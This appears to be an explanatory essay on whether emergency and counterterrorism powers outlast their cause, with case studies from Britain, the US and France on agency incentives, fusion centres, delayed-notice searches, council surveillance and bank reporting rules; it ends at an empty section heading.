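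On 12 January 2010, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010) that the search power violated the right to privacy. *European Court of Human Rights finds against the Government in Gillan case* (MacDonald, 2010) reported the same day that the decision was unanimous and rejected the approach of the House of Lords. The judges objected to the breadth of the power at every stage. An officer could authorise searches merely because they were "expedient", which the court took to mean no more than helpful, and nobody had to consider whether they were necessary or proportionate. Once searches were authorised, a constable did not need a reason for choosing one passer-by over another. The judges saw a clear risk of arbitrary use and noted that police were searching Black and Asian people disproportionately often.

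The judgment became final on 28 June 2010. By then Britain had a new coalition government, which had promised to reverse some of Labour's security laws. On 8 July the home secretary, Theresa May, told Parliament that police could no longer use section 44 to search people without reasonable suspicion.

Parliament kept a narrower power to search people without suspicion. This power, section 47A, took effect in 2011, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 confirmed it. A senior officer must now reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place, and must consider the searches necessary to prevent it. An authorisation can last at most 14 days and cover no more ground than necessary. No force in Great Britain used the new power until September 2017, when a bomb partly exploded on an Underground train at Parsons Green. Police then searched roughly 130 people.

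So the number of searches fell from more than 200,000 a year to none for several years. It is possible that officers switched to other powers. The most obvious candidate was a 1994 law that allows searches without suspicion where police expect serious violence, but its use also collapsed over the same period. (It rose again after 2017, to about 18,000 searches in 2019/20, because of concern about knife crime.)

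Section 44 was unusually easy to attack because the people police stopped knew about it and could complain or sue, the government published the number of searches every year, and officials could not point to a single terrorist the searches had caught. Secret surveillance powers have none of these weaknesses, since the people affected rarely find out. Still, British law gave police more power in 2012 than in 1993, before Parliament first let them search people for terrorist materials without suspicion.

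### Cuts that partly grew back

Britain loosened its restrictions on terrorist suspects less, and later tightened them again. In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign suspects. Parliament replaced it in March 2005 with control orders, which also applied to British citizens. Without a trial, the home secretary could impose long curfews on suspects, ban them from using phones and the internet, and make them move to another town. Ministers could renew the orders every year without limit, and used them on 52 people over six years.

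In December 2011 Britain's coalition government replaced control orders with terrorism prevention and investigation measures, or TPIMs. These required stronger grounds, could not force anyone to move to another town, and lasted two years at most. Parliament restored forced relocation in 2015. In 2021, after attacks in London by men recently released from prison, it raised the time limit to five years. The current law is stricter than the 2011 version but milder than control orders, so restrictions on suspects have loosened and tightened in response to events.

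The American reforms of the 1970s are stronger evidence against the ratchet, because they came while the Soviet Union was still a threat. During the Cold War, the FBI had secretly tried to disrupt lawful political groups, the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and the National Security Agency had obtained copies of their international telegrams. A Senate committee under Frank Church exposed all this in 1975 and 1976. The attorney general, Edward Levi, issued rules restricting the FBI's domestic security investigations, and the number of open cases fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to several hundred by late 1976. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a special court's approval for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

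Later officials loosened many of these limits. Attorneys general relaxed the FBI's rules in 1983, 2002 and 2008, and Congress widened surveillance powers considerably after 2001. But the limits on the FBI and on wiretapping held fairly well for about 25 years, and the special court still exists. The companion reform, the National Emergencies Act, was less effective. Surveillance powers have also been cut more recently, including through the end of bulk phone records collection in 2015 and the lapse of Section 702 in 2026.

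### How much of the ratchet survives

Comparisons across countries offer some support for the ratchet. Karen Rasler and William Thompson, in *War Making and State Making* (1985), studied long runs of data for Britain, France, Japan and the United States. They found that global wars tended to raise spending and taxes permanently, but smaller wars mostly did not. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Some of that erosion may have other causes, because leaders who want to weaken democracy have a motive to declare emergencies.

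Neither study measures whether emergency powers outlast their cause. To do that, a researcher would need to say when each cause ended, and in cases like Northern Ireland the two sides disagreed about this.

The evidence does support a weaker claim than the ratchet. Keeping an emergency power usually takes only a routine vote, a signature or nothing at all, while cutting one back takes pressure from outside the agencies that use it. A foreign court and a new government brought about the end of Section 44, pressure from judges and the same government ended control orders, and a public scandal led to limits on the FBI's domestic spying. Such pressure can remove most of a power, but it is much less likely when the power is secret, or when the people it affects are too few or too unpopular to create it.

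## Agencies with an interest in the threat

If agencies rarely give up powers without outside pressure, one reason may be that they need the threat. Critics of counterterrorism often make this charge, but they apply it to several kinds of behaviour that require different evidence.

An organisation has an interest in a threat continuing when it would gain more from that than from the threat ending, whether in budgets, jobs, legal powers or prestige. An agency can have this interest and still dread an attack, and a threat that is real but contained probably suits it best. Having the interest does not prove that anyone acts on it, just as dentists earn their living from tooth decay but still tell their patients to brush.

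### Four explanations for one pattern

Suppose attacks fall for ten years while an agency keeps reporting that the threat is as serious as ever. The agency may be right. If it is wrong, there are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What officials do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the threat alive | They pass up a real chance to end it, because they would lose by ending it | Orders or testimony; effort that drops when success is close |
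| Overstating the threat | They describe it in public as worse than they believe it is | Internal estimates lower than public ones; forecasts that come out too high year after year |
| Widening the definition | They count milder cases as serious ones become rare | Analysts who re-rate old files, without seeing the dates, give them higher ratings than the files got at the time |
| Honest caution under one-sided blame | They believe what they report but act on tiny risks, because only a missed attack can end a career | Internal and public estimates agree; caution eases when needless intrusion also carries a penalty |

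Keeping a threat alive and overstating it both involve bad faith, but definitions can widen without anyone noticing. Officials who are blamed for missed threats but not for excessive precautions would also be cautious, even if their agency had nothing to gain from the threat.

Blame can have a large effect on whom officials watch. An official might think there is a 1 percent chance that a suspect will attack. If a missed attack would hurt the official's career 1,000 times as much as a needless investigation, it makes sense for the official to keep watching anyone whose risk is above about 0.1 percent. If needless investigations became 50 times as harmful to the official's career, the threshold would rise to nearly 5 percent, and the official would close the file while still believing that the chance of an attack was 1 percent.

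### Budgets and unsolved problems

The best-known theory of why agencies grow comes from William Niskanen, an economist and former US Defense Department analyst. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that the head of a bureau tries to maximise its budget, because salary, reputation and influence tend to rise with it. The legislature knows how much it values the bureau's work, but only the bureau knows what the work costs, so the bureau can offer a set amount of work for a set total budget, which the legislature must take or leave.

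Suppose the first analyst in a counterterrorism office is worth $99,000 a year to the legislature, each further analyst is worth $2,000 less than the one before, and every analyst costs $60,000. A legislature that knew this would pay for 20, since the 21st is worth only $59,000. But the bureau can ask for 40 analysts and $2.4 million. Together the 40 are worth $2.4 million, so the legislature loses nothing by agreeing. The bureau ends up twice as large as it should be, and the loss on the last 20 analysts cancels the net benefit of the first 20.

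In this theory, the bureau's budget depends on what legislators *believe* about the threat. If they decide that the threat has halved, each analyst is worth less to them, and the largest budget they will accept falls. The bureau therefore has a motive to overstate the threat, but it doesn't need to prolong the actual threat.

Niskanen's assumption about motives is too simple, as he later partly conceded. He came to think that officials care most about how much their budget exceeds the minimum cost of doing the work. Some agencies have also turned down growth. The political scientist James Q. Wilson described in *Bureaucracy* (1989) how J. Edgar Hoover resisted having the FBI take on drug enforcement because he feared it would corrupt his agents. And legislatures can audit a bureau or compare it with others, which weakens its monopoly on information about costs.

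Niskanen said little about bureaus that could end the problem they work on. Powell (2019), in *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist*, modelled that situation as a principal paying an agent to deal with a threat. In most long relationships, each side keeps its promises because the other could punish it later. Powell found that this arrangement tends to fail when solving the problem would leave the agent with a continuing burden and take away most of its power to hurt the principal.

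In a simplified example with invented numbers, the United States pays a foreign government $10 million a year to contain an armed group. If the government destroyed the group, it would lose those payments and face $2 million a year in new costs, perhaps because a hostile neighbour no longer feared it. If it values next year's dollar at 90 cents today, losing $12 million every year is equivalent to losing $120 million now (12 divided by 0.1). The group costs the United States $30 million a year in damage and payments, or $300 million by the same calculation. A single payment of, say, $200 million for destroying the group would therefore leave both sides better off.

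But neither side can safely act first. If the United States pays in advance, the government can take the money and leave the group in place. If the United States promises to pay afterwards, the government cannot enforce that promise once the group is gone. Paying in instalments may produce some early progress, but the last remnant of the group is the government's only leverage, so it has a reason to leave that remnant alone.

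Patience usually makes cooperation easier, because patient people give more weight to future punishment. Kwakwa writes in *How Power Dynamics Hinder Problem-Solving between Allies* that in Powell's model, patience makes the problem harder to solve. In the example above, a government that valued next year's dollar at 95 cents would need at least $240 million instead of $120 million, so one side would have to trust the other with twice as much. Kwakwa adds that the principal still prefers paying the agent to doing the job itself, even as success becomes less likely. Her main case is Pakistan, which helped the United States drive Soviet troops out of Afghanistan and was then left to cope with the aftermath. When the Americans wanted help against the Taliban after 2001, Pakistan demanded far more.

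Powell's model fits a foreign government better than a domestic agency. Congress can promise FBI agents other work and keep the promise, and few agencies could end terrorism even if they tried. A contractor with a single counterterrorism contract is a closer match than an agency, because the firm may have nothing else to sell.

### Military aid and host governments

Before Powell's article, *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (Bapat 2011) applied similar reasoning to American military aid. If a host government receives aid only while a terrorist campaign continues, it has little reason to hasten the campaign's end. Bapat's model also predicts that aid will discourage the government from negotiating with the terrorists. He tested both predictions on data for 1997 to 2006 from Seth Jones and Martin Libicki's dataset of terrorist groups, and the results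 supported them. Aid did not get groups to disarm, but it helped keep them out of power, which partly served American interests.

The finding is hard to interpret because the United States does not hand out aid at random. A more recent study, described in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, found that American defence spending abroad was more likely to go to countries facing terrorist threats. Aid and long terrorist campaigns would then occur together even if aid had no effect. A long campaign also does not show that the government is prolonging it on purpose, because the government may have lost interest in a settlement.

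Boutton (2015) reports in *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* that aid was associated with more anti-American terrorism when the recipient had a rival state or was a personal dictatorship. These governments have more urgent uses for the money than fighting terrorism, such as arming against a neighbour or buying the loyalty of factions that might stage a coup. By contrast, Indonesia, which had an elected government, received American help after the 2002 Bali bombing and almost eliminated the international terrorist threat from its territory.

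Of the cases here, Yemen comes closest to a government keeping a threat alive. The United States cut its aid to Yemen in 2005, which Boutton thinks taught President Ali Abdullah Saleh that his country would get little attention without al-Qaeda. Boutton attributes a series of mysterious prison escapes, and Saleh's amnesties for al-Qaeda leaders, partly to a desire to secure aid. After al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch tried to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official called the plots "a blessing for us". The remark shows that the government benefited, but not that it arranged the escapes, which sympathisers among the guards could also explain.

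### How definitions widen as cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people can widen a definition without meaning to. In the first of its seven studies, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After the first 200, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix kept judging the dots as before.

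Most attempts to remove the effect failed. It appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed and paid people to stay consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became stricter about what counted as blue. The effect also appeared in more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last study, people reviewed 240 research proposals, and as clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who reduce a problem may fail to notice their success, because they compare each new case with the improved conditions.

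Later work has narrowed the finding. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment but sometimes told people after each answer whether they were right. With this feedback the effect reversed, and people called fewer dots blue as blue dots became rare. Older experiments on baggage screening found a similar pattern, with people missing many more weapons when few bags contained one. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they got feedback, but changed little or not at all without it. The three researchers conclude from the wider literature that the tendency to miss rare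 targets is fairly consistent, while the tendency to widen categories is weaker and less regular. The widening may also depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

Widening seems most likely when the standard is vague, nobody knows how common real cases are, and people don't learn whether they were right. An analyst who assesses tips about possible extremists works under conditions like these. If a suspect never attacks, the analyst may not know whether the suspect was harmless or the investigation scared them off. A baggage screener looking for guns has a much clearer standard and is more likely to err by missing them. The analyst does know that terrorists are rare, though, which could also lead to missed cases.

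The experiments tested individuals over short periods, while agencies change their definitions over years, through memos, training and law. Lord Jellicoe's proposal to extend Britain's powers to international terrorism was a deliberate argument, which the dot experiments do not explain. The experiments are more relevant to the daily sorting of cases, where nobody decides to change the rule.

### What the United States built after 2001

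The Washington Post's *Top Secret America* (2010), an investigation by Dana Priest and William Arkin, counted 1,271 government organisations and 1,931 private companies working on counterterrorism, homeland security or intelligence. At least 263 of the organisations were new or had reorganised since the September 2001 attacks. An estimated 854,000 people held top-secret clearances, about 265,000 of them contractors. Their work overlapped considerably, with 51 federal organisations and military commands tracking the money of terrorist networks. The totals include much intelligence work unrelated to terrorism, so they overstate the size of the counterterrorism apparatus.

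To explain why such an apparatus lasts, the law professor Aziz Huq argues that major changes tend to come after shocks in a political system where many people can block a new law. Changes made after attacks mostly add powers. Groups inside and outside government then come to depend on the new arrangements, and they can use their access to information and politicians to resist cuts. Huq compares this with Pakistan's army, whose dominance in politics grew out of the military threat from India at the country's founding.

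After the US government failed to get access to encrypted phones, a senior intelligence lawyer privately advised colleagues to wait for an attack in which encryption had demonstrably hindered the police. Huq takes this as evidence that agencies know how useful a shock can be. The advice was opportunistic about timing, but it doesn't show dishonesty about the threat, because the lawyer may well have believed that the access was necessary.

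Huq's larger worry is that a security apparatus could later help a government weaken democracy, for instance by letting officials watch journalists without a judge's approval. He doesn't claim to show that this has happened in the United States. Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson, two other law professors, give less weight to attacks and argue that cheaper data storage and computing would have produced a surveillance state anyway. Huq replies that technology does not determine which agency gets a power or who must approve its use. They could both be right if technology explains why surveillance grew and the attacks explain much of its legal form.

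### Fusion centres

State and local governments run fusion centres, where police and other agencies pool information about possible threats and share it with the federal government. Federal grants helped set them up after the 2001 attacks. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the findings of a two-year investigation into the centres. Its staff had read 610 draft intelligence reports that the centres produced over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. Reviewers at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third. Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS did publish, only 94 had any connection to terrorism. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot.

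DHS could not say how much it had spent on fusion centres. Security Magazine reported that government estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion. One centre had written a report on a Muslim community group's list of recommended books.

The investigators also found a gap between what officials said in public and in private. POGO's *Senate Report Silent on Fusion Center Reliance on Contractors* notes that DHS officials publicly called the centres a centrepiece of counterterrorism strategy, while one official described some of their intelligence as "a bunch of crap". This gap is good evidence that officials exaggerated how useful the centres were, but it doesn't show whether they exaggerated the danger from terrorists.

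Defenders of the centres had some reasonable replies. DHS said the investigation was out of date, inaccurate and too focused on written reports, and that it ignored the benefits to local governments. The parent Senate committee denounced its own subcommittee's report and said the centres had played a "significant role" in many recent terrorism cases, according to Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union. DHS officials said the centres had helped to uncover one such case, a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway (Los Angeles Times, *Anti-terror data centers criticized*, 2012). The subcommittee had looked at several of these cases and could not confirm that the centres' contribution was as important as DHS claimed. Still, a centre can help local police without sending anything useful to Washington, and the count of reports would miss that.

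The network survived, and Sena (2026), writing in *Statement for the Record* as president of the centres' national association, put the number of centres at 80. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, he asked Congress to continue the grants and station more federal intelligence staff at the centres. The head of such an association would probably ask for this whether or not the centres were worth the money, so the request is weak evidence either way.

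### Whether the spending was worth it

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that by 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the 2001 attacks. They assumed that this extra spending prevented 45 percent of the losses that terrorists would otherwise have caused. An attack like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010 might have done $100 million of damage, so the spending would save $45 million per attack. It would therefore break even only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

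The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. By the same formula, the spending would break even if an attack costing $200 billion, comparable to the September 2001 attacks, would otherwise happen about every 14 months, or if a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion would otherwise happen once every 30 years. Mueller and Stewart think such catastrophes are far less likely than that, and they accuse officials of reasoning from worst cases without asking how probable they are. Anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is a serious possibility will be less persuaded by their argument.

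Some security spending is worthwhile by their method. In a 2008 study of aviation, they estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, which is cheap by the standards of American regulation, while air marshals cost about $180 million per life saved. A government that made this comparison could have kept the doors and cut back on the marshals.

If Mueller and Stewart are right about the overspending, agencies may have exaggerated the threat, but frightened voters and legislators who feared blame could have produced the same budgets even if agencies had not exaggerated. Cost-benefit analysis can show that a budget is too large without showing who wanted it that large.

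### Agencies that succeed, shrink or change targets

Agencies also gain from visible success. The CIA's reputation rose after it found Osama bin Laden in 2011, and letting him escape to protect its budget would have been an absurd risk. An organisation can also survive solving the problem it was founded to address. The American charity now called the March of Dimes funded much of the work on the first successful polio vaccine, then turned to birth defects when polio receded. An organisation that expects to find new work has less reason to prolong the old problem. This is a good objection to the claim that agencies deliberately preserve threats, but a weaker objection to the claim that they exaggerate them, because success against a frightening enemy brings more credit than success against a weak one.

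Government agencies change targets when political priorities change. In 2002 the FBI moved about 400 agents from drug cases to counterterrorism. *Stretched Thin* (2026), by Democrats on the House Transportation Committee, accused DHS of diverting resources from disaster relief to immigration enforcement. DHS was created in response to the 2001 attacks, but its leaders can evidently find it other work. Small units that work on only one threat therefore have the strongest interest in that threat persisting.

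The intelligence office at DHS, a unit of roughly that kind, had about 1,000 employees in early 2025. That summer the Trump administration planned to keep only 275, then suspended the plan within days after law enforcement organisations and Jewish groups objected. It later resumed the cuts more slowly, and by May 2026 about 550 people remained, according to Nextgov's *House panel approves slate of DHS intelligence reform bills* (2026). As Huq's account would predict, people who depended on the office defended it, though they could only limit the cuts. *Law enforcement groups sound alarm over potential DHS intel rollback* (Barr, 2025) lists the fusion centres' association among these defenders. Congress had created the office in response to terrorism, but leaders of the National Sheriffs' Association defended it partly by citing organised crime and threats to elections, as CBS News reported.

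Governments can also have reasons to say too little about a threat. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained in April that DHS had not issued a public terrorism bulletin for nearly a year, despite at least four extremist attacks in the United States since the start of the war with Iran. The complaint came from political opponents, but such a long gap would be surprising if bureaucratic self-interest alone decided what DHS announced.

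### Why attack counts cannot settle the question

The most important objection is that attacks are rare because the measures work, as supporters of renewal argued in Britain. If so, officials who keep warning of a serious threat after ten quiet years may be describing what would happen without the measures.

The number of attacks can't show whether agencies are right about the threat, because it equals the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, and the public usually sees only the result. A country with two attacks in a year may have had two attempts that nobody stopped, or 200 attempts of which its agencies stopped 99 percent. In the first case, it could probably cut its agencies with little harm, but in the second, the same cuts might lead to an attack every couple of days.

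Counts of foiled plots are a poor measure of how well an agency prevents attacks. They leave out people whom the agency deters and include some plots that would have collapsed anyway or that depended on an informant's help. It would be more useful to vary the protection for reasons unrelated to the threat, for example by assigning extra patrols to railway stations at random, or to send testers with fake bombs through security. Such experiments can test a particular measure but are less useful for judging a whole agency, partly because attackers may move to a less protected target. The halving of the DHS intelligence office was a larger change, but its effect is hard to isolate because the war with Iran began during the same period. A rise in attacks could have come from the war, the cuts or both.

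## Powers used beyond their original purpose

Mission creep is the use of a power for purposes other than the one that justified granting it. Officials who hold a power often find uses for it that nobody mentioned when lawmakers debated granting it. Researchers who study databases call a similar process function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data system properly does. Each new use seems only slightly different from the last, so people can easily miss that the system now does a different job.

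Mission creep happens within the existing rules, or at least within what officials can plausibly claim the rules allow, so it doesn't go to a vote in the legislature, and officials have no need to hide it. Abuse breaks the rules, as a police officer does by looking up a former girlfriend in a database, and as FBI staff did by searching Section 702 data in ways their own rules forbade. Authorised expansion changes the rules, as Parliament did in 1984 when it extended Britain's terrorism powers to international groups.

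Three tests help to identify it:

- **Target.** Do officials use the power on the kind of people they said it was for?
- **Offence.** Do they use it against the kind of crime they described, or one of similar seriousness?
- **Agency.** Do the bodies that asked for the power use it, or do others?

Whether a power has been used beyond its original purpose depends on how that purpose is defined. A law's text is often much broader than the public case for it, so a use can be legal and still surprise people who supported the law.

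### Secret searches in drug cases

Section 213 of the Patriot Act lets federal agents search a home or business secretly and tell the occupant afterwards, normally within 30 days. A judge must approve each warrant. Agents can sometimes take evidence too. Witmer-Rich (2014) writes in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* that police often make such a seizure look like a burglary, perhaps by a rival drug gang.

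In 2005 Howard Coble, who chaired the House subcommittee on terrorism, dismissed criticism of delayed-notice search warrants as "alarmist rhetoric" and pointed out that they made up only 61 of 32,000 federal search warrants, The Washington Times (2005) reported. By fiscal year 2020, courts were issuing close to 20,000 a year. More than 70 percent were for drug cases, and agents used the warrants in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations, or roughly 1 percent of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* lists 16,987 requests for fiscal year 2023, of which judges refused 73. Drug cases accounted for 72 percent of the warrants, fraud for 6 percent and weapons for 5 percent.

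Terrorism accounted for between 0 and 1.4 percent of requests each year from 2006 to 2011, according to Witmer-Rich's count, and for 51 of more than 11,000 requests in 2013, according to the digital rights group EFF.

Whether this is mission creep depends on whether the drug cases are compared with the law's text or with how officials described the power. Section 213 covers any federal crime, including drug crimes, and the Justice Department argued that it only codified what courts already allowed. Two of the main earlier cases did concern suspected methamphetamine labs. But EFF recalls that law enforcement insisted it needed the power against terrorism, and James Comey, then a senior Justice Department official, said that agents should use it only "when it really, really matters". The drug cases don't match those statements.

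The growth may also look more alarming than it is. Witmer-Rich thinks the figures probably mix secret searches of buildings with phone tracking, GPS monitoring and email collection. Congress ordered the annual count to monitor secret searches of homes, but no one can tell from it how many of those searches took place.

### School places in Poole

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, including local councils. It allowed surveillance to prevent ordinary crime or disorder as well as terrorism, though newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law.

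In February 2008 Poole Borough Council, on England's south coast, began watching Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children. The couple owned two properties, one of them inside the catchment area of a popular school, and two callers had told the council that the family was only pretending to live there. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010), an education officer checked both properties every day for three weeks and once followed Paton's car, with children in it, along ten roads to a school. The council had not interviewed the parents first. Its authorisation form gave national security as one of the grounds and named no specific crime. The council eventually decided that the family had been living in the catchment area at the relevant time, and it gave the youngest child a place.

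The tribunal found that the officer mostly drove past and never used a camera, so the Independent overstated the surveillance when it reported that the family had been "tailed round the clock". Even so, the case fails all three tests. The targets were parents and small children, the only possible offence was a fraud the council thought unlikely to lead to prosecution, and the agency was an education department.

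The council believed it was acting lawfully, but the tribunal ruled that checking a school application was not a proper purpose under the Act, according to Panopticon's *Landmark IPT Decision on Local Authority's Use of RIPA*. The ruling came more than a year after the family complained. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case* reported that Poole apologised and stopped using the power for school admissions.

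Other councils had been just as zealous. Proops's *RIPA investigated* mentions one that hid a microchip in a resident's bin, apparently to prove that the resident put it out on the wrong days. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, counted 8,575 RIPA surveillance operations by 372 councils over two years.

Parliament restricted the power in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Councils now need a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance, and the suspected offence must normally carry a prison sentence of at least six months. According to IPCO, the office that oversees British surveillance, councils' use of the power had fallen to about 310 authorisations a year by 2017 and was still at about that level in 2019.

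That is a drop of more than 90 percent, but the new law may not be the only cause. Authorisations for the police and other law enforcement agencies, which did not need a magistrate's approval, also fell by about 70 percent in the decade to 2017. IPCO suggested that tight budgets had contributed to the general decline, and worried that some authorities might soon be using surveillance too little.

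### Climate activists under a terrorism emergency

Eleven days into France's state of emergency of November 2015, the interior minister ordered two brothers, Cédric and Joël Domenjoud, to stay in their towns until the end of the COP21 climate summit. They had to report to a police station three times a day and stay home every night. Officials had proposed 103 such orders for the summit. The minister adopted 27, and police enforced 12, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Domenjoud v. France* (2024).

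Nobody suspected the brothers of terrorism, but the minister argued that violent protests would draw police away from guarding against terrorists. France's highest administrative court accepted this, holding that an order could rest on grounds other than those that justified the emergency. The agency using the power was the one named in the emergency law, but the targets and the feared offence were different.

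The European court ruled in May 2024 that the orders were "not directly linked to countering terrorism", but it partly accepted the minister's argument and upheld the order against Cédric. Unsigned intelligence notes described in detail how he had joined an attack on a nuclear waste agency's site and planned disruption at the summit, and the order came only days after the Paris attacks. The notes on Joël described meetings and radical opinions but no violence. The court found that France had violated his freedom of movement and awarded him €1,500, more than eight years after the order expired. One judge dissented, arguing that Joël had probably helped to plan what his brother carried out.

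Most of the early residence orders targeted suspected terrorists, so the climate orders were a small share of the total. But officials also used emergency powers to keep activists away from protests against a labour law and from the clearing of the migrant camp at Calais.

### Financial surveillance, from tax evasion to terrorism

American financial surveillance affects far more people, and it has changed its main target several times. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, largely because wealthy Americans and organised criminals were hiding money in secret foreign accounts. Later laws added to it:

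| Law | Main target | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act, 1970 | Tax evasion and organised crime | Banks must keep records and report large cash transactions |
| Money Laundering Control Act, 1986 | Drug trafficking | Laundering money becomes a crime, and so does splitting up deposits to avoid a report |
| Anti-Drug Abuse Act, 1988 | Drug trafficking | Identity checks on people who buy money orders and similar instruments with $3,000 or more in cash |
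| Annunzio-Wylie Act, 1992 | Money laundering | The Treasury can require reports of suspicious activity, and banks may not tell the customer |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Terrorism | Banks must verify every new customer's identity and help officials search for suspects' accounts |

Congress voted for all of this, so most of it is authorised expansion. The Supreme Court made it easier by holding in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. Officials therefore need no warrant to read the reports.

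In December 1998 bank regulators proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule that would have made banks learn where their customers' money came from and monitor whether their transactions looked normal. More than 200,000 people sent comments, nearly all hostile, and the regulators withdrew the proposal within months. But Congress met little opposition when it required identity checks after September 2001. The checks were poorly suited to preventing the attacks that prompted them, since the hijackers had opened American accounts in their own names. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found nothing in the hijackers' transactions that should have alerted a bank.

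Inflation has expanded the cash-reporting system without any vote. The Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000 in the early 1970s, when that was more than many people earned in a year, and has never raised it. An equivalent threshold today would be nearly $80,000. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2024 that adjusting for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent.

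### From a new account to a government database

A bank normally goes through these steps:

1. It asks a new customer for a name, date of birth, address and identification number, which for an American is usually a social security number.
2. It verifies the answers against a passport or driving licence, or against credit records and other databases. It keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.
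3. It estimates what normal activity for this customer would look like. Software then compares transactions with that estimate and raises an alert when something seems unusual.
4. An employee examines the alert. The bank must file a suspicious activity report if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money, aim to avoid a reporting rule, or have no apparent lawful purpose.
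5. It sends the report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), usually within 30 days. It may not tell the customer, who has no chance to correct a mistake.
6. FinCEN stores the report in a database that other agencies can search.

Some proposals for regulating cloud computing would copy the first two steps.

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Officials ran 63.9 million searches of the data.

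Nobody publishes the share of reports that turn out to be useful, but partial figures exist. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members. In a year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At a typical bank that kept track, investigators followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The GAO found that law enforcement had looked at roughly one in twenty cash reports. Both figures miss some use, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank, and some agencies search their own copies of the data.

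Terrorism accounts for little of the recorded use of these powers. Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act lets FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions at once whether they have dealt with a suspect. Of 1,065 such requests in fiscal year 2025, 58 concerned terrorism. That year, 279 subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme appeared in 636 suspicious activity reports, or about one in every 7,500 that FinCEN received.

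### The official case and the critics

Officials judge the system by its use against crime in general. Guy Ficco, head of criminal investigation at the Internal Revenue Service, said the filings are "often the first signal that something isn't right", according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. His investigators searched the data in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal year 2025. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to the reports. FinCEN also helped freeze $182 million from fraud that year and return about half of it to the victims. No one granted these powers to help victims of email scams, but few people would object to that use.

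Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. About 89 percent of the tax agency's new cases had a main subject who appeared in at least one filing, but anyone who runs a busy cash business will appear in many. The share of investigations that began with a filing, 11.7 percent, is more useful. In a FinCEN survey, 91 percent of respondents called the data valuable, but they were people who already used it, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

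Critics doubt that the system has much effect on crime. In the best-known estimate, Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that authorities worldwide recover about $3 billion of roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds each year, or 0.1 percent, and that compliance costs more than 100 times the amount recovered. Both totals are rough guesses, and money recovered is a narrow measure of the system's effect. If the rules made it even 1 percentage point more expensive to launder $3 trillion, criminals would lose $30 billion a year, ten times what the authorities recover, though much of that would go to other criminals. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to say whether Pol is right.

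Estimates of the cost of compliance in the United States vary widely. The 19 banks in the 2018 survey spent about $2.4 billion a year on it and employed about 14,000 people to do it. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated the total for the United States and Canada at $61 billion a year. The GAO studied 11 banks in detail and found that compliance made up between 0.4 and 2.4 percent of their operating expenses. The share tended to be higher at small banks.

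### Customers who lose their accounts

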